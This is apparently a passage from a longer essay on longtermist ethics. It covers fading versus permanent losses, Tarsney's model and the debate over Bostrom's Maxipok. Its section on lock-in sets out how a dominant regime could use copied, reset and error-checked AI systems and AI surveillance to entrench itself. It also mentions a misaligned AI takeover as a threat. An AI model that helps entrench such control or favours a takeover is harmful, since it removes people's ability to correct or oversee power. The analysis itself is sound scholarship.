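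Suppose value would otherwise stay level for T years. A loss of proportion m with a mean life of L years then removes about m × L/T of the future's total value, as long as L is much shorter than T. For example, a 5% loss with a mean life of 1,000 years removes about 5% × 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.005%, of the value of a million-year future.

A 1% chance that the same loss is permanent adds an expected loss of 1% × 5%, or 0.05%, which is ten times the expected loss from temporary damage. Someone who is 99% sure that the damage will fade should therefore attribute about 91% of the expected loss to the 1% chance that it won't. The two possibilities contribute equally to the expected loss when the chance of permanence is L/T, here one in a thousand.

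| Mean life of a 5% loss | Share of a million-year future lost |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 years | 0.005% |
| 10,000 years | 0.05% |
| 100,000 years | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 years | 3.2% |
| Permanent | 5% |

The comparison reverses if humanity has a short future. If that future lasts 10,000 years, the fading loss reduces its value by 0.5%, while the 1% chance of a permanent loss still reduces its expected value by 0.05%.

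### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney works out what happens when value grows while our influence over it fades. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. To test it, he imagines a philanthropist who could spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, adding about 10,000 years of healthy life, or on preventing extinction, which would raise by a small amount p the probability that a civilisation still exists in 1,000 years.

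Later events can cancel that difference. Humanity might survive the next thousand years and die out afterwards, or it might die out and another intelligent species might evolve to replace it. In either case, what the philanthropist achieved no longer matters. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they happen at a constant yearly rate, r. The expected benefit of preventing extinction is

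p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt,

where v(t) is the value at stake each year and e^(−rt) is the probability that nothing has yet cancelled the effect. The rate r works like a discount rate, although it reflects the fading of our influence and has nothing to do with impatience.

For a survived catastrophe, r also has two parts. Suppose a war brings a tyranny that has a 0.05% chance of ending each year, and that without the war the world would have had a 0.05% chance each year of coming under the same kind of tyranny. The gap between the two worlds then closes at 0.1% a year, so the damage has a mean life of 1,000 years, even though the tyranny itself would last 2,000 on average.

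Tarsney considers two futures. In one, humanity stays on Earth and v(t) is constant. In the other, it spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and v(t) grows roughly with the cube of time as humanity reaches more stars. The table gives the value of the extinction money as a multiple of the value of the public health money.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity spreads through space |
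|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity stays on Earth, money spent on preventing extinction is worth about ten times more when r, the yearly rate of cancelling events, is ten times lower. With cubic growth, it can be worth 10,000 times more, because the effect lasts into the later centuries that hold most of the value. Preventing extinction comes out ahead in the spacefaring future if r is below about 0.000135, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, r must be below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney considers the Earth threshold extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves may alone exceed it.

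These thresholds depend on numbers that Tarsney chose to be unfavourable to longtermism. He set p at two in 100 trillion by assuming that humanity could raise its chance of survival by only one percentage point even if it devoted all its work to the task for a thousand years. If p is one in 10 billion and the Earth supports 100 times as much value as it does now, the Earth threshold rises to 0.006 a year, which he thinks humanity could easily meet.

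Uncertainty about r gives more weight to long-lasting effects. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the damage has a mean life of 1,000 years and a 1% chance that it is permanent. If it still exists after 5,000 years, the probability that it is permanent rises to 60%, and after 10,000 years it is over 99%. Tarsney uses the same reasoning for the philanthropist. A one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is at most one in a million are enough to make preventing extinction worth at least 47 times as much as public health.

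He is uneasy about this result because it relies on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and many people doubt that we should base decisions on such probabilities. This worry applies less to the scores of catastrophes, which compare what follows from an event that has already happened and so leave out the tiny chance that one donor prevents it. But a score that rested on a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent damage would have the same weakness.

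Tarsney's example is extinction, and he suspects that r is higher for attempts to improve institutions or values, because later people could undo the improvements or achieve them anyway. Damage to institutions should fade faster for the same reason. His model can turn this into a score. Let h be the yearly chance of extinction and a the extra yearly chance that something erases the damage. If humanity stays on Earth, the share of future value lost is

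m × h / (h + a).

A 5% loss scores 0.005%, as before, when the extinction rate h is one in a million and the repair rate a is one in a thousand. If h is also one in a thousand, the score rises to 2.5%, because humanity is then as likely to die out as to repair the damage first. If value grows cubically, the fraction h / (h + a) is raised to the fourth power, and the score with these equal rates is only 0.3%, because the damage has usually faded before the most valuable centuries arrive.

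### Does everything short of extinction wash out?

Some people who care about the far future think that only extinction has lasting effects. On this view, even world wars and global dictatorships eventually stop affecting how good we should expect the future to be. History gives some support, since empires, religions and borders have changed constantly, and the studies of persistence described above cover at most about six centuries. Tarsney adds that experts often forecast politics and economics poorly, and that it is hard to find anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead.

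But an effect can persist after it becomes impossible to trace. Tarsney gives the example of a society whose moral values improve or worsen by one step in each period, with equal probability. If a disaster pushes the society down from level 3 to level 2, nobody could later tell how much of its position was due to the disaster, yet its expected position stays one step lower forever than it would have been. Damage washes out only if something pulls the society back towards the course it would have taken.

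*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, argues that the washing-out claim would justify a narrower aim than Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The narrower aim is to maximise the chance that civilisation of human origin survives. If misaligned AI took power from humanity, or even killed everyone, it would probably build a civilisation of its own. That civilisation would be human in origin, so someone with only the narrower aim would have no long-term reason to prevent the takeover, although Ord ranks misaligned AI as the greatest existential risk.

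In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people who fear an AI takeover for its effects on the distant future must believe that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by people. If they can judge that, it is hard to see why they couldn't also judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China. They might answer that human societies resemble one another more than any of them resembles an AI civilisation, but MacAskill thinks human futures also vary enormously in value.

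He also doubts that extinction is as permanent as it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody on Earth did. He suggests that if these replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. A permanent 5% loss would then be a fifth as bad as extinction instead of a twentieth. These are guesses, and Tarsney reports that plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

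### How AI could preserve a constitution

A long history of change does not guarantee that change will continue. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the fullest case that society could settle in this way. They discuss four reasons why past states were unstable and argue that AGI could remove all of them.

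| Source of change | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the war | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese communism changed when new leaders took over | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Inventors may run out of major discoveries, or one power may be too far ahead for them to matter |
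| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup, or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and police |

The proposed process begins with a group that already dominates the world's armies and economy and wants to preserve a set of rules. Writing the rules down would not be enough, because unforeseen cases always arise. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a modern invention. But an artificial mind could discuss the rules at length with the founders, and people could consult it long after the founders had died.

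The group then makes exact copies of this mind. Computers can correct errors by comparing several copies and keeping whatever most of them contain. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of a particular error, the majority of three copies is wrong 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.001% of the time. If the copies are kept on different continents, some would survive an earthquake or a local war.

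AI systems next take over the jobs that keep the regime in power, from policing to electricity generation. They have to learn as the world changes, and learning might alter their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the regime could restart the original mind for every difficult decision, regularly reset working systems to an earlier state, and have less experienced copies check the experienced ones. MacAskill compares restarting the original mind to having the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton interpret the US Constitution instead of the Supreme Court.

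Finally, the regime has to keep anyone else from becoming strong enough to threaten it. It could assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a great deal. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the regime controlled powerful weapons and stopped rivals from leaving Earth to build up strength elsewhere.

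They are especially confident that such a society could last for millions of years on Earth. Aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that one could last for a trillion years. These claims are about what would be feasible after AGI, and mostly not about how likely anyone is to do it.

MacAskill adds that the group need not be a single world power, since two countries could build all their military and police AI to obey the same treaty. He also lists other technologies that would help rulers keep control. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. A regime that could design its citizens could make them approve of it, so it would not need to oppress them.

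### Star systems that nobody can take

Lock-in could also happen without a dominant regime if groups settle different star systems. A territory is *defence-dominant* if holding it is much easier than conquering it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons why star systems may be like this. An attacker would have to reach and hit targets light years away, while the defenders could surround themselves with protective clouds of dust or threaten to destroy everything worth capturing. If an attack would fail even when the attacker had far greater resources, whoever first settled a system could keep it indefinitely.

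The groups that were strongest when settlement began would therefore have a lasting advantage. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after AGI. He estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. If settlement is first come, first served, the groups that can launch earliest will get the most star systems. If governments auction the systems, the richest groups will get the most.

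A war before that time could change the shares without anyone intending it. If it moved 10% of all star systems from a group that would have used them well to one that got half as much value from them, the future would lose 5% of its value. Trade might recover part of the loss, since the second group could sell systems it didn't value highly. Defenders have lost their advantage before. Castles and trenches protected people until someone invented better ways to attack, so the shares would be permanent only if no such inventions remained.

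### From a few years to forever

A regime does not need any of this technology when it takes power. MacAskill describes a world government that can at first secure its position for only ten years, uses those years to secure another 20, and then uses the 20 to secure 40. He calls the point at which each extension makes the next possible "lock-in escape velocity". *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a version in which a dictator extends a ten-year hold on power by 20 years, develops AGI during that time, and can then stay in power indefinitely.

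Whether a regime can last indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 20% in the first stage and halves at each later stage, the regime has about a 65% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 20%, the regime has an 11% chance of surviving ten stages, which would take about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually.

This is why damage that would normally fade might become permanent if lock-in comes before repair. If people have a yearly chance a of repairing the damage, and there is a yearly chance k that someone locks in the world as it then is, lock-in comes first with probability k / (k + a). With a at 1% and k at 0.01%, this is about 1%, the figure in the calculation at the start of this section. With k also at 1%, it is 50%. A tyranny that would collapse within a century in ordinary times is therefore far more dangerous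 if it arises shortly before AGI.

*Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill notes that rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, as in the religious persecutions of Tudor England and Stalin's purges, and he expects some to use better tools if they get them. But k covers only lock-ins that preserve the damage. If a different government won power first and made its own rules permanent, the damage would end for good.

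### What could undo a lock-in

Error correction protects stored goals only against random faults. If the founders gave the original mind a subtly wrong idea of the constitution, every copy would have the same error, and a majority vote would not reveal it. The founders would still have locked something in, but perhaps not what they intended. Goals might also drift as AI systems learn. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of their argument and admit that they can't rule out every source of drift. In their view, a regime that feared drift enough could stop all progress in philosophy and technology. But if it stopped progress too early, it might never be able to leave Earth, where the ageing Sun will end complex life in one to two billion years.

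Finnveden and colleagues also assume that someone learns how to make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal. Nobody yet knows how, though they point out that a dominant regime would need only human-level systems and could take its time. If nobody finds a solution, they expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, so failure would probably not bring back ordinary political change. Conflict could also arise inside the regime. For example, if it relied on copies of human minds, each copy might put its own happiness first. Their main uncertainty about how a regime could protect itself is whether centralised control would let hackers cause trouble everywhere at once.

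Outside shocks seem less threatening. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million a year. Even if every such disaster destroyed the regime, the regime would last a million years on average, and a 5% loss would still take away 3.2% of the value of a million-year future. An AI civilisation should also withstand these disasters better than ours, since asteroids and volcanoes kill mainly by blocking sunlight and machines could run on nuclear power. Aliens are the exception, because they could be stronger than any regime on Earth when they first met it.

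Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he named lock-in as one of his argument's weakest points. He called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and had only informal notes by Riedel to draw on. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel helped to write, adds much of the missing detail about technology, but it can't offer evidence from experience because no institution has ever worked this way.

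A dictator could also give up power or have a change of heart, though MacAskill thinks this is unlikely in someone who never has to hear an opposing argument. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody may want to create rules they couldn't later change themselves, and that most people might come to similar views about what is good if they reflected for long enough. In that case, even a disaster that changed who held power might have little effect in the end.

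Founders could also protect a constitution against coups while letting voters amend it, so later generations could repair the damage. If nine in ten of the regimes that could lock in a damaged world allowed such repairs, and people made them, the chance of a permanent 5% loss would fall from 1% to 0.1%. Permanent and fading damage would then each contribute about 0.005% of the future to the expected loss.

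## Is preventing existential catastrophe enough, or do smaller permanent losses matter as much?

Someone can accept that a catastrophe humanity survives might do permanent damage and still think it deserves little attention, because losing all of the future is twenty times worse than losing 5% of it. Many people who care about the distant future have therefore concentrated on preventing existential catastrophe, and Bostrom's Maxipok rule supports this focus.

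### Bostrom's rule and Beckstead's adjustment

Bostrom began the argument in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". Humanity could one day settle a vast number of stars, but the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year, so delay reduces the future's value. Extinction would reduce it far more. If settled space could support people at a constant level for a billion years, a million-year delay would lose about 0.1% of the future's value. One percentage point of extinction risk would reduce its expected value by 1%, as much as a ten-million-year delay. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing should make minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". By 2013 he had extended the advice to anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, with Maxipok as a rule of thumb.

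In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out that Bostrom reached this wider conclusion without estimating how much any available measure would reduce the risk. Beckstead had found a related gap in 2013. Bostrom had compared reducing existential risk with speeding up development and with helping people now, but not with other ways of permanently improving the future. Beckstead instead proposed that what matters most is how our actions change the world's trajectory, whether by preventing an existential catastrophe or in some other way.

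He agreed that preventing extinction would do far more good than improving social norms enough to make the future a millionth better. But besides the size of each problem, the choice of which to work on also depends on how much effort each already receives and how much an extra person could achieve. He thought the adjustment favoured broad efforts, such as better education, science and political systems, because nobody can predict in detail which events will have lasting effects.

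Bostrom replied in an email that Beckstead published. He warned that we can always make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, but that this eventually leaves only "do what is best", which is useless as advice. He argued that being stuck forever in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He also said that Maxipok does not require direct methods such as asteroid defence, so someone could follow it by improving education.

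He wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", the very good and the very bad. If they range continuously from bad to good, people need a more complicated calculation. One reason he gave to expect a sharp division is that extinction is close to all or nothing. Another is that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. But he allowed that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them.

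### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi set out the more complicated calculation in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on it. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, so P_b is that probability under the baseline and P_x the probability if people take the action. K is the expected value of the future if no existential catastrophe occurs, and K_b and K_x are its values in the two cases. If the future after an existential catastrophe is worth nothing, its overall expected value is P × K, and the action changes it by

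P_x K_x − P_b K_b = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b).

The first term on the right is the action's *existential impact*, the value it adds by changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the value it adds by improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens. The second term includes P_x because an improvement has value only if humanity avoids catastrophe. A diminution, Ord's proportional cut in all later value, lowers K but does not change P.

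In their main example, Strong World Government, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at every later time.

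K_b is set at 1. Without the government, P_b is 0.99. With it, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, for a net effect of −0.04. The government would make the future worse, yet anyone who followed Maxipok would have to support it. The break-even loss is 1%, since a government that lowered later value by exactly 1% would leave the expected value unchanged at 0.99. Dangers unrelated to the choice don't change this threshold. If humanity had only an 80% chance of surviving them, for example, both impacts would shrink by a fifth.

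The example assumes that the risk lasts only one century and that the loss is certain to be permanent. Both assumptions matter a great deal. The table gives the expected value of the future when one of them changes, ignoring temporary losses.

| Case | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Permanent loss is 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The 1% risk returns in each of ten centuries | 0.90 | 0.95 |
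| The 5% loss has a 10% chance of being permanent | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The government becomes the better choice if the risk would otherwise return for six centuries or more, or if the chance that its harm is permanent is below 20%. The example shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not how often it does. In a real decision, people would have only a poor estimate of the extinction risk and almost no basis for the 5% figure.

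### When would Maxipok be right?

MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok as the testable claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the distant future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, every action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Suppose the only options are a programme that raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81% and one that makes every surviving future 2% better. The first is as good as making every surviving future 1.25% better, so the second is the best action. But the second has no existential impact, so the restated Maxipok would be false.

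Preventing existential catastrophe would be enough if Dichotomy held. On this view, whatever we do, the future's value will be either close to zero or close to a single high value, so we could change only the odds of each.

For Maxipok to hold, the upper cluster would have to be extremely narrow. Suppose every surviving future were worth between 99 and 100, and the chance of survival were 80%. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top would add 0.8 units of expected value, and one percentage point of extra survival would add about 1 unit. The two gains would be nearly equal even though this example is close to all or nothing. The differences among surviving futures would have to be small compared with the changes in risk that people can actually bring about, which may be well under a percentage point.

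MacAskill and Assadi find three serious arguments for Dichotomy, although it looks implausible at first. For example, a dictator whose rule could never end might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between.

### Would good societies converge?

One argument builds on Bostrom's suggestion that sufficiently good civilisations approach the best course. Any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might eventually achieve 90% of it. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough and lets the rest escape. If this is right, a catastrophe that people survived but that left the world somewhat poorer or crueller would do almost no lasting harm, because the survivors' descendants would eventually reach nearly the same future.

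Wealth is one mechanism that might produce such convergence. People gain less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, but the good they can do for others may keep growing in proportion to what they spend. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral causes. An extra unit of personal spending then adds about 1/x, which falls below the 0.001 added by moral spending once x exceeds 1,000. Someone with 2,000 units to spend would divide them equally, and someone with a million would give 99.9% to moral causes. If future people are enormously rich, most of the world's resources could go to moral causes even if people care about them only slightly.

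But a weak desire for something else could have the same effect. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby, and these desires may never be fully satisfied. Others might want to be richer than everyone else. Each would be satisfied by being the richest, but only one of them can be, so together they could spend without limit. People with moral aims could also be wrong about what is good and, for example, build endless temples to their god.

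A defender could reply that people who want to do whatever is right, without having decided what that is, should come to agree as they share evidence. But people who simply care about different things, such as one who cares about chickens and another who cares about cows, have no such reason to agree. The reply therefore depends on how many powerful people in the future will want to do whatever is right, which nobody knows. MacAskill and Assadi add that a ruler might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Some people also expect cultural competition to push every society towards the same form, but a single ruler with no rivals would escape that pressure, and later generations might understand it well enough to resist.

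### Is there a ceiling on value?

The second argument, which does not depend on agreement about morality, is that perhaps there is a limit to how good a future can be and any reasonably good civilisation would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who live at peace on a restored Earth, or elsewhere if they choose. Most of us would not trade this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, however good it was. That suggests the utopia already has a large part of the value of the best possible future.

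On one version of this view, the value of an outcome is f(S), where S is the sum of everyone's wellbeing and f always rises but levels off, as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, does. A permanent loss can greatly reduce this value. The table shows the effect of a catastrophe that halves total wellbeing forever, with S scaled so that f(S) = tanh(S) and extinction set at zero.

| Total wellbeing without the catastrophe | Value without it | Value with wellbeing halved | Share of value lost |
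|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.462 | 39% |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.5% |

In the last row, a disaster that destroyed half of all future wellbeing would be only a two-hundredth as bad as extinction, and Maxipok would be a good guide. But this depends on where the ceiling is. If it's too high, as in the first row, halving wellbeing halves the value. If it's so low that the world has nearly reached it already, a long future adds little, and the case for caring so much about extinction disappears too.

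Another problem with bounded views is that what we should do today would depend on how well things went in ancient societies or on other planets, since their wellbeing is part of the total. If the universe contains a vast alien population, anything humanity does will change that total by a tiny proportion, and over such small changes value rises almost in proportion to wellbeing. MacAskill and Assadi infer that people who believe value has a ceiling should, in practice, behave much like people who don't. In that case, halving humanity's future wellbeing would again remove about half the value of humanity's future.

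Suffering is the hardest problem for the idea that possible futures cluster in value. Suppose the future will certainly be a hell in which huge numbers of beings live long lives of agony. A new technology might end civilisation painlessly before this begins, but if it fails, the hell will be ten times larger. It seems reasonable to use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below about 10%. If so, ten times as much agony is about ten times as bad, and there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good one can be. Very bad futures could then differ in value by any amount, so they would not cluster.

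This asymmetry would also undermine the reason for preventing extinction. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. If a single utopia comes close to the upper limit on value while suffering keeps adding up across all those systems, the worst future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make humanity's survival bad on average, which would remove the reason to follow Maxipok.

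### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The third argument is about efficiency. Perhaps some way of using matter and energy produces vastly more value than nearly anything else a civilisation is likely to do. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. If such a product exists, a future society that didn't make it would produce almost no value compared with one that did.

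To make this precise, they ask whether ordinary uses of resources that do some good are, on average, less than a thousandth as good as uses within 10% of the most efficient use we have reason to expect. They warn that the worthlessness of almost all possible arrangements of matter is weak evidence about the arrangements people are likely to choose. For example, almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors reliably makes them.

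Some people's reports support the idea that the best experiences are far more valuable than ordinary ones. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. The novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, thought a few seconds of the bliss he had felt might be worth ten years of life. Taken literally, and assuming the bliss lasted five seconds, this would make each second more than 60 million times as valuable as a second of ordinary life. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But a factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a thousand, and people may not be able to measure intensity in this way.

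Other evidence suggests a smaller range. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may follow a similar rule. That rule might hold within one kind of experience but not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either is many times better than eating ice cream.

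Choices between gambles are also evidence against an enormous range in how good experiences can be. Suppose someone can have either ten years as good as the best moments of their life, or a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible and otherwise ten neutral years. Many people would take the guarantee, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. They may be failing to imagine how good it could be. Evolution gave people a much greater capacity for pain than for joy because a fatal injury can happen in minutes, and nothing that happens in minutes helps reproduction as much as such an injury harms it. Other kinds of minds might not have the same limit on joy.

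MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim, even if only pleasure matters. The claim is harder still to assess if beauty or satisfied preferences matter too. There seems to be no way to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful thing is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium existed, futures would fall into two clusters only if a single group decided how to use all resources. MacAskill and Assadi expect that several groups may divide space among themselves. If groups that make valorium control 30% of the resources, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value. That share could be anything from 0% to 100%, and individuals can also divide their own budgets between moral and selfish ends. A war that slightly changed the shares could therefore do permanent damage without coming close to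 an existential catastrophe.

How much surviving futures vary in value depends partly on the number of groups. If three groups each have an independent 50% chance of using their share well, the future could easily achieve anything from none of its potential value to all of it. With 10,000 such groups, the total would almost always be between 49% and 51%. Surviving futures would then cluster tightly, which seems to support Maxipok. But this assumes that the groups' choices are independent and that nothing can change each group's 50% chance. If a global disaster made every group slightly crueller and lowered that chance to 45%, the whole cluster would move from around 50% of potential value to around 45%.

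The second general objection is that we don't know the answers to these questions. Suppose someone thinks Dichotomy is as likely to be true as false. If it's true, the world government does no lasting harm, but if it's false, the government lowers the value of the future by 5%. The expected loss is 2.5%, which is more than the 1% gained by preventing extinction. Only someone more than 80% sure of Dichotomy should support the government.

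This calculation assumes that the future would be equally valuable whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the future were more than four times as valuable given Dichotomy, a 50% chance that Dichotomy is true would be enough to justify the government. MacAskill and Assadi ask whether any of the three arguments supports such a difference. One possible reason for it is that societies converge only if there are objective moral facts, and that everything matters less if there are none. They reply that objective facts would not guarantee convergence, since people can ignore them. A ceiling on value gives no reason to think the best futures are better than they would be without one.

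The argument from valorium is stronger. Some methods of comparing moral theories treat an ordinary harm, such as stubbing a toe, as equally bad on all of them, and valorium then makes the best future far more valuable. But the same reasoning applies to ever more extreme theories. Someone who gives extra weight to the view that the best uses are a thousand times better must also consider the view that they are 100,000 times better. That view raises the stakes a hundredfold, and the person could hardly be a hundred times less confident in it. Repeating the step makes the expected value grow without limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight to theories that imply enormous value.

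### What can still be said for Maxipok?

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. One reply to the 2026 paper is that a weaker form of Dichotomy would be enough to make Maxipok useful. Perhaps most of the changes that could be locked in, and that would predictably make the future worse, would leave less than a tenth of its value, which would make them existential catastrophes themselves. If a severe lock-in destroys 90% of the future's value and a mild one destroys 5%, the mild kind must be 18 times as likely to do as much expected damage. Nobody has good estimates of how likely either kind is, so this weaker form is much harder to dismiss than the strict one.

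The weaker form would still leave open what people can do about smaller losses. Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two forms of longtermism. *Minimal longtermism* holds that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources towards existential risks from technology. *Expansive longtermism* holds that there are many very different ways to greatly improve the far future, that the far future determines which option is best in nearly every decision, and that both claims would remain true even if more than half of the world's income went to improving it. They think the expansive form may be true, but that the arguments for it are much weaker than those for the minimal form.

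Most of the measures for which Greaves and Tarsney find a fairly robust case reduce existential risks from technology. They also find some promise in space settlement and in charitable funds that grow for centuries before being spent. They are very uncertain about attempts to improve moral values or political institutions permanently. Huge numbers of talented people have been trying to do this for thousands of years, often in opposite directions. There is also no obvious mechanism that would make such improvements last, whereas extinction is plainly permanent, and any estimate of their benefits relies on guesswork. Greaves and Tarsney suggest starting from the assumption that any given choice barely affects the long-term outcome, and changing that assumption very little when the evidence is weak.

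If AI-enforced institutions turn out to be feasible, they would supply the missing mechanism, but they would not make the benefits easier to estimate. Crowding depends on the project. Many people campaign for democracy, but few work on how governments should divide up other star systems.

The same caution applies to harm. If we can't say how a new constitution would affect the next million years, we also can't confidently say that a war would make those years 5% worse. But we don't need to know that to justify preventing a large war, since doing so also lowers the risk of extinction. Greaves and Tarsney list less conflict between great powers among the indirect ways to reduce existential risk, along with better education and health systems that can detect a pandemic early. Someone who follows Maxipok would therefore support much of the same work as someone worried about catastrophes that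 humanity survives. They would disagree mainly about refuges, how to plan for a war's aftermath, and trade-offs like the world government.

Rivals may also find it easier to agree on Maxipok. The United States, China and Russia could agree not to destroy the world without agreeing on what kind of world they want. Each would be much more likely to see another's effort to lock in better values as an attempt to win.

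In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues the opposite, because there is more room to improve surviving futures than to improve the odds of survival. He assumes, using illustrative figures close to his own views, that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding near-total loss this century, and that a surviving future would on average be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

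The ratio depends heavily on how good surviving futures are assumed to be. If they were already 90% as good as the best, removing the risk would add 18% and perfecting them only 8%. The room for improvement is also a poor guide to the harm a catastrophe could do, because Ord's exchange rate between a permanent loss and the chance of survival stays the same however far the future falls short of the best.

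MacAskill considers tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring, the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that improving futures in which humanity survives is in the same range of priority as securing survival. Diminishing returns on reducing existential risk could also narrow the gap between the two. For illustration, Greaves and Tarsney assume that the world spends about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, and that the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already being spent. If an extra dollar now does ten times as much good there as it would if spent on improving institutions, the advantage would disappear once spending on risk reached $10 billion a year. If it does 10,000 times as much good, spending would have to reach $10 trillion a year.

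Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that longtermists in the effective altruism movement now give more priority to dangers from AI other than extinction than they used to. She has seen little discussion that gives the very long run as the reason. The change could also be explained by the speed of AI progress, concerns about US governance, greater optimism about aligning AI with human aims, or social pressures within the movement. The shift is therefore weak evidence that Maxipok is wrong.

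The online essay *Beyond Maxipok* argues that avoiding existential catastrophe is necessary but not sufficient for a great future. It proposes a second aim, a good process of collective reflection, which would almost certainly also be needed to steer towards such a future. Bostrom had similarly recommended, in his reply to Beckstead, working towards a civilisation that could be trusted to resolve moral uncertainty well.

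MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a wider category of "grand challenges", meaning events for which the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. If a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening, as Ord estimates, and would permanently reduce the value of the future by 2%, it would just qualify, even if it had no chance of causing extinction.

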